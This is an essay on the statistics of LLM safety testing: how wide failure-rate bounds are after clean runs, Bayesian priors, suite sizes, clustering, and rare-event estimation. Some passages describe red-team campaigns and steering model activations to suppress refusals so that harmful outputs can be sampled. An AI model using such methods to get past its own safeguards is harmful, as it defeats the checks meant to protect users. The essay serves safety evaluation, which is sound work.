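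This guarantee is weak for a safety decision because it holds only on average across all the units. Armstrong and colleagues say that they give up the guarantee for each individual unit in exchange for shorter intervals. A developer could have correct intervals for 19 ordinary checkpoints and a badly wrong one for the twentieth, dangerous checkpoint. The method also assumes that each estimate has an approximately normal error, which is a poor assumption for a result like 0 failures in 50.

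### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as nuclear plant protection systems, often have test records with no failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that using a complete prior distribution is dangerous in this situation. Few assessors can justify every detail of the distribution, and with so little data the unjustified details can determine the result.

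Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only a partial statement, such as "there is a 10% chance that p is at most 1%." Infinitely many priors agree with this. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior probability for the claim, and reports that probability as a guarantee. For a clean run on 50 prompts and the claim that p is at most 5.8%, the worst case is easy to find:

1. The 10% of the prior at or below 1% supports the claim. It supports it least if it all sits at exactly 1%, where a clean run is least likely. The probability of a clean run there is 0.99^50, or 60.5%.
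2. The other 90% can sit anywhere above 1%. It does the most damage just above 5.8%, where the claim is false but a clean run is still as likely as possible, at 5%.
3. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior probability of (0.1 × 0.605)/(0.1 × 0.605 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 57%.

So a reader who is willing to say only this much beforehand can be sure of a posterior probability of 57% for the 5.8% bound, far below the 95% attached to it. The guarantee improves quickly with a stronger prior statement:

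| Prior probability that p ≤ 1% | Guaranteed posterior probability that p ≤ 5.8% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 61% | 95% |
| 80% | 98% |

More testing also helps. Starting from a prior probability of 10%, a 95% guarantee requires 104 clean prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the share of similar past systems that turned out to be as good as hoped, reduced somewhat for caution. For a model developer, that could be the share of comparable checkpoints whose failure rate was at most 1% on a much larger suite.

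The worst-case prior depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call such conservatism "relative, not absolute" and derive the worst case for a different claim, that the system will get through its next m uses without failing. Suppose the evaluator keeps the same 10% statement and asks whether another 50 prompts will also be clean. By their formula, the worst prior now puts the other 90% of the probability at a failure rate of about 3.8%, and the next 50 prompts are guaranteed at least a 29% chance of all being clean. Reusing the prior from the first claim would give 37%, which is too optimistic.

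A drawback of taking the worst case is that it relies on an implausible prior, since nobody believes that a checkpoint's failure rate must be either 1% or just over 5.8%. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that these priors do not describe the assessor's actual beliefs. They also show that the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies the prior in more detail. An evaluator with good evidence can therefore move gradually from a cautious guarantee toward a full posterior.

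### Does the new checkpoint resemble the earlier ones?

Every method that uses evidence from earlier checkpoints assumes that the new one is similar to them. The simplest version of this assumption is exchangeability, under which, before testing, each checkpoint is equally likely to be the worst. With five earlier checkpoints, the new one then has a one in six chance of being worse than all of them. A developer would need 19 earlier checkpoints to be 95% confident, before testing the new one, that it is no worse than the worst of them. Few developers have 19 comparable checkpoints with well-measured failure rates.

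The number of independent examples can be even smaller when checkpoints share a base model. Ten snapshots from one training run may have nearly the same failure rate because they inherited it from that model. They are good evidence about an eleventh snapshot from the same run, but they may count as little more than one example for a checkpoint built on a new base model. A hierarchical model that treats them as ten separate draws will then understate the uncertainty. It needs a level for the training run as well as one for the checkpoint, and a developer with two runs has only two observations at the run level.

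Training often aims to change the behavior that the suite measures. A developer who retrains a model because it gave dangerous answers about self-harm expects the failure rate to change, so the old rate is a poor center for the prior. Assuming an improvement is also risky, because the test is meant to measure whether the training worked. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component as having a new failure rate and use a joint prior for the old and new rates. This lets an assessor state how confident they are that the new version is at least as good as the old one, without assuming they are equal.

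Doubt about resemblance can also go directly into the prior. Suppose an evaluator thinks that the new checkpoint probably follows the family's Beta(1, 99) distribution, but allows some chance that it doesn't and assumes nothing about its failure rate in that case. Salako and Muhammad mention this approach, called ε-contamination, as another kind of partial prior. Taking the worst case for the unknown part gives these 95% bounds after 50 clean prompts:

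| Probability that the checkpoint follows the family's distribution | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 6.5% |

At 90%, using the earlier checkpoints still gives a posterior bound half as large as Clopper–Pearson's 5.8%, but at 50% the posterior bound is higher than Clopper–Pearson's.

### The frequentist objection and the Bayesian reply

Frequentists object that an informative prior makes the bound unreliable for the very checkpoints that a safety test should catch. With 50 prompts, the Beta(1, 99) bound is right in only about 6% of runs if the true failure rate is 10%, and in only 72% if it is 2.5%, whereas Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95%. Strict frequentists such as Neyman also reject assigning any probability to a fixed failure rate. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it usually has the best evidence for a prior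 and benefits from an optimistic one.

Bayesians reply that poor coverage at a true rate of 10% matters only to the extent that such a rate is plausible. To them, the probability of a fixed but unknown quantity reflects the odds at which a particular person would bet on it. Pawitan and colleagues trace this definition to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who required only that the person's bets never add up to a guaranteed loss. This requirement tests only whether the bets are consistent with each other, so a developer's prior can meet it and still conflict with what everyone else knows about the developer's models.

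Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by arguing that a stated prior is open to criticism. They consider a uniform prior hard to defend when evaluators already know something about related models. Arawjo, whose evalstats package uses frequentist methods, agrees that posterior probabilities are closer to what practitioners already take confidence intervals to mean. The argument that a stated prior is open to criticism is convincing only if outsiders can see the evidence for the prior. If a developer cites unpublished results from its earlier checkpoints, readers have to trust it about both the prior and the test.

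The objection about protection is correct for a public claim, because readers disagree about the prior and some have reason to distrust the developer. Every report should therefore give the Clopper–Pearson bound, with any posterior bound next to it and the prior fixed before the run. A developer can also let readers use their own priors by publishing how much prior confidence a conclusion requires. After 50 prompts with no failures, anyone who was at least 61% confident beforehand that the failure rate was at most 1% can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5.8%, whatever the rest of their prior.

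## Valid bounds that are too wide to inform a decision

The Clopper–Pearson bound needs no prior and is valid for a suite of any size, even a single prompt, where a pass gives a 95% upper bound of 95%. But a valid bound is uninformative if it is too wide to affect the decision it is meant to inform. The 5.8% bound from 50 prompts with no failures is low enough for a developer who would hold back a checkpoint only if it failed on more than one prompt in ten. A developer who has promised a failure rate below 1% can't use it to show that the promise has been met.

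### How a valid bound can fail to inform

A test suite can be too small for any result to meet the limit. With 50 prompts, the lowest possible 95% upper bound is 5.8%, so even a run with no failures can't meet a limit of 1%. An evaluator can work this out before running any prompts.

A test can be large enough to show that a failure rate is acceptable and still be likely to produce an interval that contains both acceptable and unacceptable rates. Suppose the limit is 6% and the test has 50 prompts. No failures would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, and seven or more would show with the same confidence that it is above. Any count from one to six leaves both possibilities open. Most tests would be inconclusive for a checkpoint with a true rate of 2% (64% of tests) or 10% (77%).

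A result can also be almost equally likely under either answer. Suppose a developer has retrained a model that failed on 0.1% of prompts and wants to know whether the training halved the rate. A 50-prompt suite has a 95.1% chance of showing no failures if the rate is still 0.1%, and a 97.5% chance if it is now 0.05%. Seeing no failures is therefore almost no evidence of whether the training halved the rate, even though the resulting confidence bound is valid.

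### The smallest suite that can support a claim

To claim that the failure rate is below a limit p after a clean run, the evaluator needs enough prompts that a checkpoint at the limit would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

An evaluator who wants to make the claim even after one failure needs more prompts, because the probability of zero or one failure must then be 5% or less.

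| Limit on the failure rate | Prompts needed with no failures | Prompts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

By the rule of three, lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many prompts. A suite of 50 prompts with zero or one failure can support a claim that the failure rate is below 10%, but not that it is below 1%.

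The evaluator has to choose the column before the run. Someone who plans 299 prompts, sees one failure and then extends the suite to 473 gives a bad checkpoint two chances to pass. A checkpoint with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time, more than the allowed 5%.

These are also minimum sizes, and a suite of minimum size fails many checkpoints whose true failure rate is below the limit. With 299 prompts and a limit of 1%, a checkpoint with a true failure rate of 0.5% has no failures, and so passes, 22% of the time. With 473 prompts and one failure allowed, it passes 32% of the time.

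Published percentages often don't show how many failures they are based on. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) cites a result from OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, in which an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, avoided violations on internal safety benchmarks 99.9441% of the time. If that is a simple proportion, the violation rate of 0.0559% could come from one failure in about 1,789 trials or ten in about 17,890. The 95% upper bound is 0.26% in the first case and 0.09% in the second, so only the larger test would support a claim that the violation rate is below 0.1%.

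### Splitting a suite into categories

If a checkpoint passes all 300 prompts of a suite, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.99%, just low enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. If the suite consists of ten categories with 30 prompts each, the bound for each category is much higher, at 9.5%.

The overall bound can't replace bounds on each category because it limits only the average failure rate. A checkpoint that fails on 9% of prompts about self-harm and never fails in the other nine categories has an average failure rate of 0.9%, and it passes the whole suite 5.9% of the time. A developer who reports "below 1%" for this checkpoint would be right about the average but would badly mislead anyone who runs a service for teenagers.

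Each of the ten 9.5% bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the categories are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 40%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of categories, so that each bound has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. This raises the upper bound for a category with no failures in 30 prompts from 9.5% to 1 − 0.005^(1/30), or 16%.

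A developer can get a tighter bound by deciding in advance to make only one claim, that all ten rates are below 9.5%, and to make it only if every category is clean. If any category's true rate is higher than that, that category comes out clean less than 5% of the time, so the developer makes a false claim in at most 5% of tests, with no correction needed for the number of categories. However, one failure anywhere in the suite leaves the developer with no claim, whereas the 16% bound for a clean category still holds when another category has failures.

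Claiming a low rate in each of many categories takes many prompts. To claim a rate below 1% in each of ten categories, a developer needs 2,990 prompts with the all-or-nothing rule and 5,280 with the Bonferroni correction, compared with 299 to claim only that the average rate is below 1%.

Splitting results by category widens the bounds even for a much larger suite such as SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The Chinese subset that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, 300 in each of seven categories. If a model answered all of them correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.14% overall but 0.99% in each category, or 1.6% with the correction for seven categories.

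### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

A bound compares the data with every possible failure rate. Kaur instead compares two rates, an elevated rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s, and asks how far a clean result should move someone who is undecided between them. The answer is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean run at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

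Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the odds that the checkpoint has the elevated rate by Λ gives the odds after the test. A ratio near 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio near 0 nearly rules out the elevated rate. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. These are the results for a clean run on 50 prompts, with the last column for someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely:

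| Elevated and acceptable rate | Chance of a clean run at each | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the elevated rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 0.5% and 7.7% | 0.07 | 6% |
| 6% and 3% | 4.5% and 21.8% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 2% and 1% | 36.4% and 60.5% | 0.60 | 38% |
| 1% and 0.5% | 60.5% and 77.8% | 0.78 | 44% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 95.1% and 97.5% | 0.98 | 49% |

A test run with no failures is strong evidence only against high failure rates. Fifty clean prompts nearly rule out a checkpoint that fails on 10% of prompts, but they are almost no evidence against one that fails on 0.1%, and a suite ten times as large is not much better. Even with the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a clean run is still 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%.

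Kaur concludes that public suites of a few hundred prompts are adequate to test for failures that occur at a rate of about 1%, if the prompts are independent. This is more favorable to benchmarks than much recent criticism. A run of 138 prompts with no failures halves the odds that the failure rate is at the elevated level of 1%, and a clean run of 458 divides those odds by ten.

Solving the same formula for the rate instead of the sample size gives a boundary. If τ is the likelihood ratio that someone requires, r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the elevated one, and N is the largest number of prompts that anyone could afford to run, then a clean result can be strong enough only if the elevated rate is above approximately

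p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

If the acceptable rate is half the elevated one and the requirement is to halve the odds, the boundary is 2.7% with 50 prompts and about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000, with 100,000 prompts. For failures rarer than that, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks, say openly that clean results can't certify that category, and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below the boundary, because nobody has reliable base rates for these dangers.

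If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds of the elevated rate are O, the release is worthwhile only if the ratio is at most 1/(L·O). A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad needs a ratio of at most 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. None of the 50-prompt results in the table meets this threshold, not even the one for 10%.

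The comparison depends on the two rates chosen, and it assumes that the checkpoint has one or the other. It also needs prior odds, so the problems of choosing a prior remain. Lowering the acceptable rate from half the elevated rate to nearly zero would only reduce the number of prompts needed for a tenfold change in the odds from 458 to 230.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, both results favor the acceptable rate, because a checkpoint with the elevated rate would fail about five times. The clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence for the acceptable rate as the single failure does, measured on a logarithmic scale. I expect most readers to misread this as a clean run outweighing a failure that points the other way.

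A clean run on 520 prompts outweighs one failure that is evidence for the elevated rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

### What existing suites can and cannot do

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used suites, from XSTest with 250 prompts to the SafetyBench subset with 2,100. In the calculations, the suites differ only in size. The failure rates are assumptions based on published estimates, so the results describe what a suite of a given size could show and don't rank the suites by quality.

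Seven of the eight test suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to support a failure-rate limit of 1% when no failures are observed. None has the 2,995 needed for a limit of 0.1%. Even on the largest suite, the SafetyBench subset, a checkpoint that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 12.2% chance of showing no failures (Kaur's false-certification probability).

The suites are much less useful for comparing two models. Kaur simulated 8,000 tests for each suite size, with one model failing on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%. The power, or chance of detecting this difference, was 14.9% for XSTest, 18.7% for HarmBench, 22.6% for AdvBench and 59.3% for SafetyBench. On HarmBench's 400 prompts, the models would fail about four times and twice, a difference that could easily arise by chance. An evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to reach 80% power. When the worse model fails on 8% of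 prompts, half of the suites reach 80% power.

A test suite can be large enough to support a bound of "below 1%" for one checkpoint but far too small to show that a new checkpoint is better than the old one. Developers often want to make both claims from the same run.

Skilled attackers can extract more evidence from each trial than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67, because the campaign rarely fails against either kind of model. A high attack success rate therefore indicates a good test only if the same attack mostly fails against acceptable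 models. To measure this, a developer needs reference models of both kinds and must count each campaign as one trial, even if it involved a hundred prompts.

### Whether a better formula would help

Some formulas do give needlessly wide bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, which computer scientists often use for guarantees about averages, gives the 95% upper bound

p̂ + √(ln 20 / 2n),

where p̂ is the observed failure rate. For no failures on 50 prompts, this is 17%, three times the exact bound of 5.8%. To claim a rate below 1% after a clean run, an evaluator would need 14,979 prompts with Hoeffding's bound instead of 299. The inequality holds for any independent measurements between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, in which half of the prompts fail. Pass/fail results vary much less when failures are rare, and the exact bound takes advantage of this.

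Switching from Hoeffding to Clopper–Pearson tightens the bound on the same data and keeps it valid, but switching methods again cannot tighten it further. Any method that reports a bound below 5.8% after no failures on 50 prompts is wrong more than 5% of the time for checkpoints whose true failure rate is just above that bound. The Jeffreys bound, for example, is wrong this often when the true rate is 4%. For runs with failures, the same argument rules out any bound below Clopper–Pearson's, as long as the method never reports a smaller upper bound for a larger number of failures.

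A tighter 95% bound from the same 50 passes either gives up coverage at some failure rates or uses additional information. That information can come from a prior or from changing which cases the test samples.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Engineers who study rare events, such as the collapse of a bridge, have long used importance sampling to avoid waiting for the event to happen by chance. Applied to a language model, it works as follows:

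1. Build a proposal, which is an altered version of the model, or of the distribution of prompts, that produces failures more often.
2. Sample from the proposal and record the failures.
3. Give each failure a weight equal to its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of samples.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 responses to a certain prompt, and an altered version makes every such failure a thousand times more likely, so that it fails once in ten. About 50 of 500 responses from the altered version would be failures, each given a weight of 1/1,000. The resulting estimate is 0.01%, which matches the original model's failure rate, and its standard error is about 13% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 555,000 responses for the same precision.

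Real proposals don't raise the probability of every kind of failure equally. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls the main danger under-coverage. If half of the failure probability in the example came from a kind of response that the altered model almost never gives, nearly every run would report about 0.005%, half the true rate, with a small error bar. The method would still be correct on average, but only because a rare run would find one of the missing responses and give it an enormous weight. This is a bad kind of error for a safety claim because the typical estimate is too low but looks precise.

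#### Rare responses to a single prompt

A model that refuses a request once may comply later, because it samples its words at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

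Angell and colleagues estimated these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by building unsafe versions of each model, adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusal less likely. Their estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling. The method requires a reliable automatic judge of harm and access to the model's weights, which an outside tester who can only send prompts doesn't have. The comparison also left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples had found no harmful response. Evaluators would most want a better method for those requests, and agreement on the others is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for them.

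Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rarer events. They trained the proposal by adjusting the model's weights, which requires no examples of the failure, and tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. The models were small (GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters), and the events in that family were artificial, defined by the presence of particular tokens. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. This is impressive for events so rare, but an estimate that may be 16 times too low is hard to use for deciding whether a model meets a fixed limit.

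In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered one. Their method pauses periodically, uses the model's internal representations to judge which partial responses seem more likely to end in the failure, and shifts the remaining sampling budget toward those. They report better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

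These methods produce estimates without the guarantee of a Clopper–Pearson bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a method that guarantees a lower bound on the probability of harm, rather than an upper bound. A language model assigns a known probability to every next token, so the probability of a complete response can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The method searches the tree of possible responses, favoring branches whose internal representations in the model resemble those of harmful ones, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. This total can't exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the search, so the bound doesn't need a confidence level. However, a poor search makes the bound too small to be useful, and the bound depends on the automatic check that decides which responses are harmful.

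In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, and its responses were classified as harmful or not using a simple keyword list. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens at the standard temperature, direct sampling found no harmful responses and gave a 95% interval of zero to 5.2% for the probability of one. The tree search gave a lower bound of about 0.00004%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, with the same budget and a similar request, the upper bound was about 26%, which is expected from only 12 responses with none harmful, and the lower bound was about two in 100 trillion.

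Finding a harmful response can prove that a model isn't perfectly safe, and developers can use the response in further training, but it can't show that harm is rare. A safety claim depends on the upper limit on the rate of harm, which the search doesn't change. For Llama, the upper limit is still about 100,000 times the lower limit.

#### Failure-prone prompts

Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the prompts instead of the responses. They took templates for school mathematics problems, with slots for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7.

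Their procedure starts by filling the slots at random. After each batch, it makes the slot values that appeared in the failures more likely in the next batch. After ten batches, it mixes the learned distribution with the original one, so that no version becomes impossible to draw, and computes a weighted estimate with a 99% interval.

In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer problems than random sampling for an interval of the same width. Most gains were far smaller, and there was almost no gain where failures were spread widely. The best case also depended on a majority vote, which counted a problem as a failure only if most of 16 attempts were wrong. This filters out random slips and leaves systematic errors. With a vote among four attempts, the gain on the same template and model was a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. A safety test normally counts each harmful reply, so the smaller figure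 is probably the better guide.

The intervals rely on a normal approximation, and the reported gains include only settings where the intervals covered the true rate about 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues could check coverage because they had estimated the true rate from a billion resampled results. An evaluator with a new checkpoint has no such estimate, so they can't tell whether their interval is reliable.

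The larger obstacle for a small suite is that the procedure uses failures to update its sampling distribution, so a batch with no failures leaves the distribution unchanged. Each batch in the experiments had between 500 and 100,000 problems, and when a model had no failures even in a million, Kim and colleagues reported the exact binomial interval instead. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* describes a related problem with another method that searches for triggering inputs. For the rarest events, the method often finds none, and its estimate is then zero. A reader could easily mistake this for proof of safety, as with the Wald interval.

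#### What this means for 50 clean prompts

None of these methods lowers the 5.8% bound after a clean run on 50 prompts. The prompt-based procedure has no failures to use. The response-based methods can show how likely the checkpoint is to fail on each of the 50 prompts if given it again, but the bound concerns prompts that the evaluator didn't draw. Even if the evaluator proved that the checkpoint never fails on those 50, it might always fail on 5% of the prompts in the pool, since a random sample of 50 would miss all the failing prompts 7.7% of the time. To rule that out, the evaluator needs more prompts or prior evidence about where the failures are.

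## Which failure rate a bound refers to

When a model passes all 50 prompts in a suite, the 5.8% Clopper–Pearson upper bound applies to its failure rate on prompts from the same pool. Readers of a safety report usually care about a different rate, such as how often the deployed model will fail its users. A bound can have 95% coverage for one rate and far less for another, so a report needs to state which rate its bound refers to.

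### The suite, the pool and actual use

Because a model's replies to one prompt vary between runs, each prompt has its own failure probability. Averaging these probabilities over different sets of prompts gives different rates:

| Name | What it averages over | What changes when someone repeats the test |
|---|---|---|
| Suite rate | Repeated runs of exactly these prompts | The model's sampling and the grading |
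| Pool rate | All prompts in the pool behind the suite | The prompts as well |
| Rate in use | The requests that users send, under the settings they use | The users and settings as well |

The failure rate p in the earlier calculations is the pool rate. A checkpoint that always fails on 5% of the pool and never on the rest has a pool rate of 5%, but its suite rate is zero if the suite happens to miss all the failing prompts. Its rate in use is above 5% if users send the failing kind of request more often than it occurs in the pool.

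### Twenty prompts, fifty runs each

Suppose an evaluator writes 20 prompts, runs each one 50 times and sees no failures in 1,000 responses. With n = 1,000, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound of 0.30%.

This is a valid bound on the suite rate even if the 20 prompts have different failure probabilities. The formula assumes that the probabilities are equal, which is when a clean run is most likely for any given average. Differences between prompts therefore only make the bound more conservative.

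A bound of 0.30% is far too low for the pool rate. Suppose the checkpoint always fails on 10% of the prompts in the pool and never on the rest. A random set of 20 prompts has a 12.2% chance of containing no failing prompt, in which case all 1,000 responses pass. It has a 27.0% chance of containing exactly one, which gives 50 failures in 1,000 responses and a bound of about 6%. In both cases the pooled bound is below the true 10%, so a nominal 95% method is wrong in 39% of tests.

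To bound the pool rate safely, the evaluator has to treat each prompt as one trial. With 20 prompts and no failures, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. Running each prompt only once would have given the same bound, because repeats cannot rule out the possibility that the checkpoint always fails on some prompts in the pool and never on others.

| Quantity | 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean responses to 20 prompts |
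|---|---|
| Average failure rate on these 20 prompts | 0.30% |
| Highest failure rate on any of the 20 | 5.8% |
| Average failure rate on new prompts from the pool | 13.9% |

With 1,000 different prompts run once each, the bound on the pool rate would be 0.30%. An evaluator collecting 1,000 responses learns much more about the failure rate on new prompts by writing more prompts than by repeating existing ones, though writing prompts may cost more than running them.

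Repeated runs are more useful if failures are random slips spread over many prompts. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's sampling. For n questions with K runs each,

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. Running every question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running every question four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Under those assumptions, 20 questions run 50 times each give about as precise an average as 58 questions run once.

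### How much refusals vary between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured this variation on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and the seed fixes the random draws. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label differed among the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of the requests.

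For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement depends strongly on temperature. A single run matched the majority label of five runs at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

Larsen concludes that a single run misclassifies about 7.5% of prompts and recommends several runs per prompt. These mismatches go in both directions, so the measured failure rate isn't necessarily wrong by 7.5 percentage points. At a fixed temperature, one run of each prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but a majority vote can hide failures. In one of Larsen's examples, a model refused a request for a copyrighted passage 10 times, helped partially 7 times and complied fully 3 times. "Refusal" is the most common label, so a majority vote would record no failure.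 To estimate a failure rate, an evaluator should average the runs instead of voting.

A user can also repeat a request. Among the 454 model-request pairs with at least one fully compliant response, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two. A persistent user can therefore have a good chance of success even when the rate per response is low.

The variation also differed by topic. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels matched. In the detailed analysis of Llama, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. One run may therefore be enough for some categories and far too few for others. None of the four models is large by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models vary as much.

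Testing at temperature 0 can make the results more stable, but it changes the failure rate being measured. Miller gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one-third and one. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more probable answer, and the score rises to 75%. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. A safety run with no failures at temperature 0 doesn't bound the failure rate of a product that runs at temperature 1.

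### Prompts that resemble each other

Fifty runs of one prompt are an extreme case of clustering, in which results within a group are more alike than results from different groups. Prompts also form clusters if they share a template, topic or conversation, or are translations of one request. Larsen's filter for duplicates and near-duplicates left 491 of AdvBench's 520 requests. But a filter that compares wording can't detect two differently worded requests for the same thing.

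Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise average. For n prompts in groups of m, with a correlation ρ between results in the same group, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, the correlation between two runs of one question is one-third. With m = 50, the formula turns 1,000 responses into an effective 58, in agreement with the variance calculation. For the standard example of 50 clean prompts, now written from ten templates with five prompts each, the results are:

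| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 0.25 | 25 | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 25.9% |

The middle rows are approximate because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the probability of a run with no failures. For example, if failure rates vary between templates according to a beta distribution with a correlation of 0.25, the exact bound is 8.8%.

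An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because all the results are identical. Miller's clustered standard error adds the products of deviations from the average for every pair of results in the same cluster. With no failures, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is zero too. The evaluator can instead estimate the correlation from other checkpoints that failed more often, or use the 25.9% bound, which counts each template as one trial and holds for any correlation within templates.

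The effect can be large on ordinary benchmarks. Miller computed simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was three times the simple one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the simple one. Safety suites that translate the same requests into many languages could have a similar problem.

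Bowyer and colleagues tested whether clustered standard errors work on small benchmarks. They simulated right and wrong answers to benchmarks in which each group of questions had its own accuracy, scattered around an overall accuracy. At small sizes, intervals from both simple and clustered standard errors had less than their nominal coverage. The comparison also included Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, but only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group had the right coverage at every size.

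The simulation is good evidence against ignoring clusters and against relying on clustered standard errors when there are few clusters. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian model, which again assumed the distributions that generated the data. Answers in the same simulated cluster were also strongly correlated, with a correlation above 0.59 in half of the benchmarks.

### Coverage on a fixed set of prompts

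Sometimes a claim is about the suite itself, as when a developer compares two checkpoints on the same published prompts. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) presents a method for this case that uses repeated runs to estimate how success probabilities vary across a fixed set of problems. The same calculation could estimate the share of prompts in a safety suite on which a checkpoint fails at least 5% of the time.

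The method depends on how much results vary when the problems stay the same. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every repeat of the test gives 50%, so the score has no sampling error as a measure of this set. A formula that treats the problems as fresh random draws would give the score the largest variance possible. Ye uses the smaller variance, in four steps:

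1. For various values of k, count the share of problems that the model solved at least k times.
2. Take a candidate distribution of success probabilities across the problems. Compute the shares it would produce on average and how much they would vary over repeated runs of the same problems.
3. Keep the candidate if the observed shares fall within the margins that this variance allows.
4. Report the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest among the candidates kept.

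If the runs are independent, Ye's main theorem guarantees at least 95% coverage for any number of problems and runs and any individual success probabilities. This coverage is conditional on the prompts and holds for all bounded quantities at once, so an evaluator may choose what to report after seeing the data. The guarantee makes the margins conservative. In simulations with 100,000 draws per setting, they failed in at most 0.2% of draws, although the method allows 5%.

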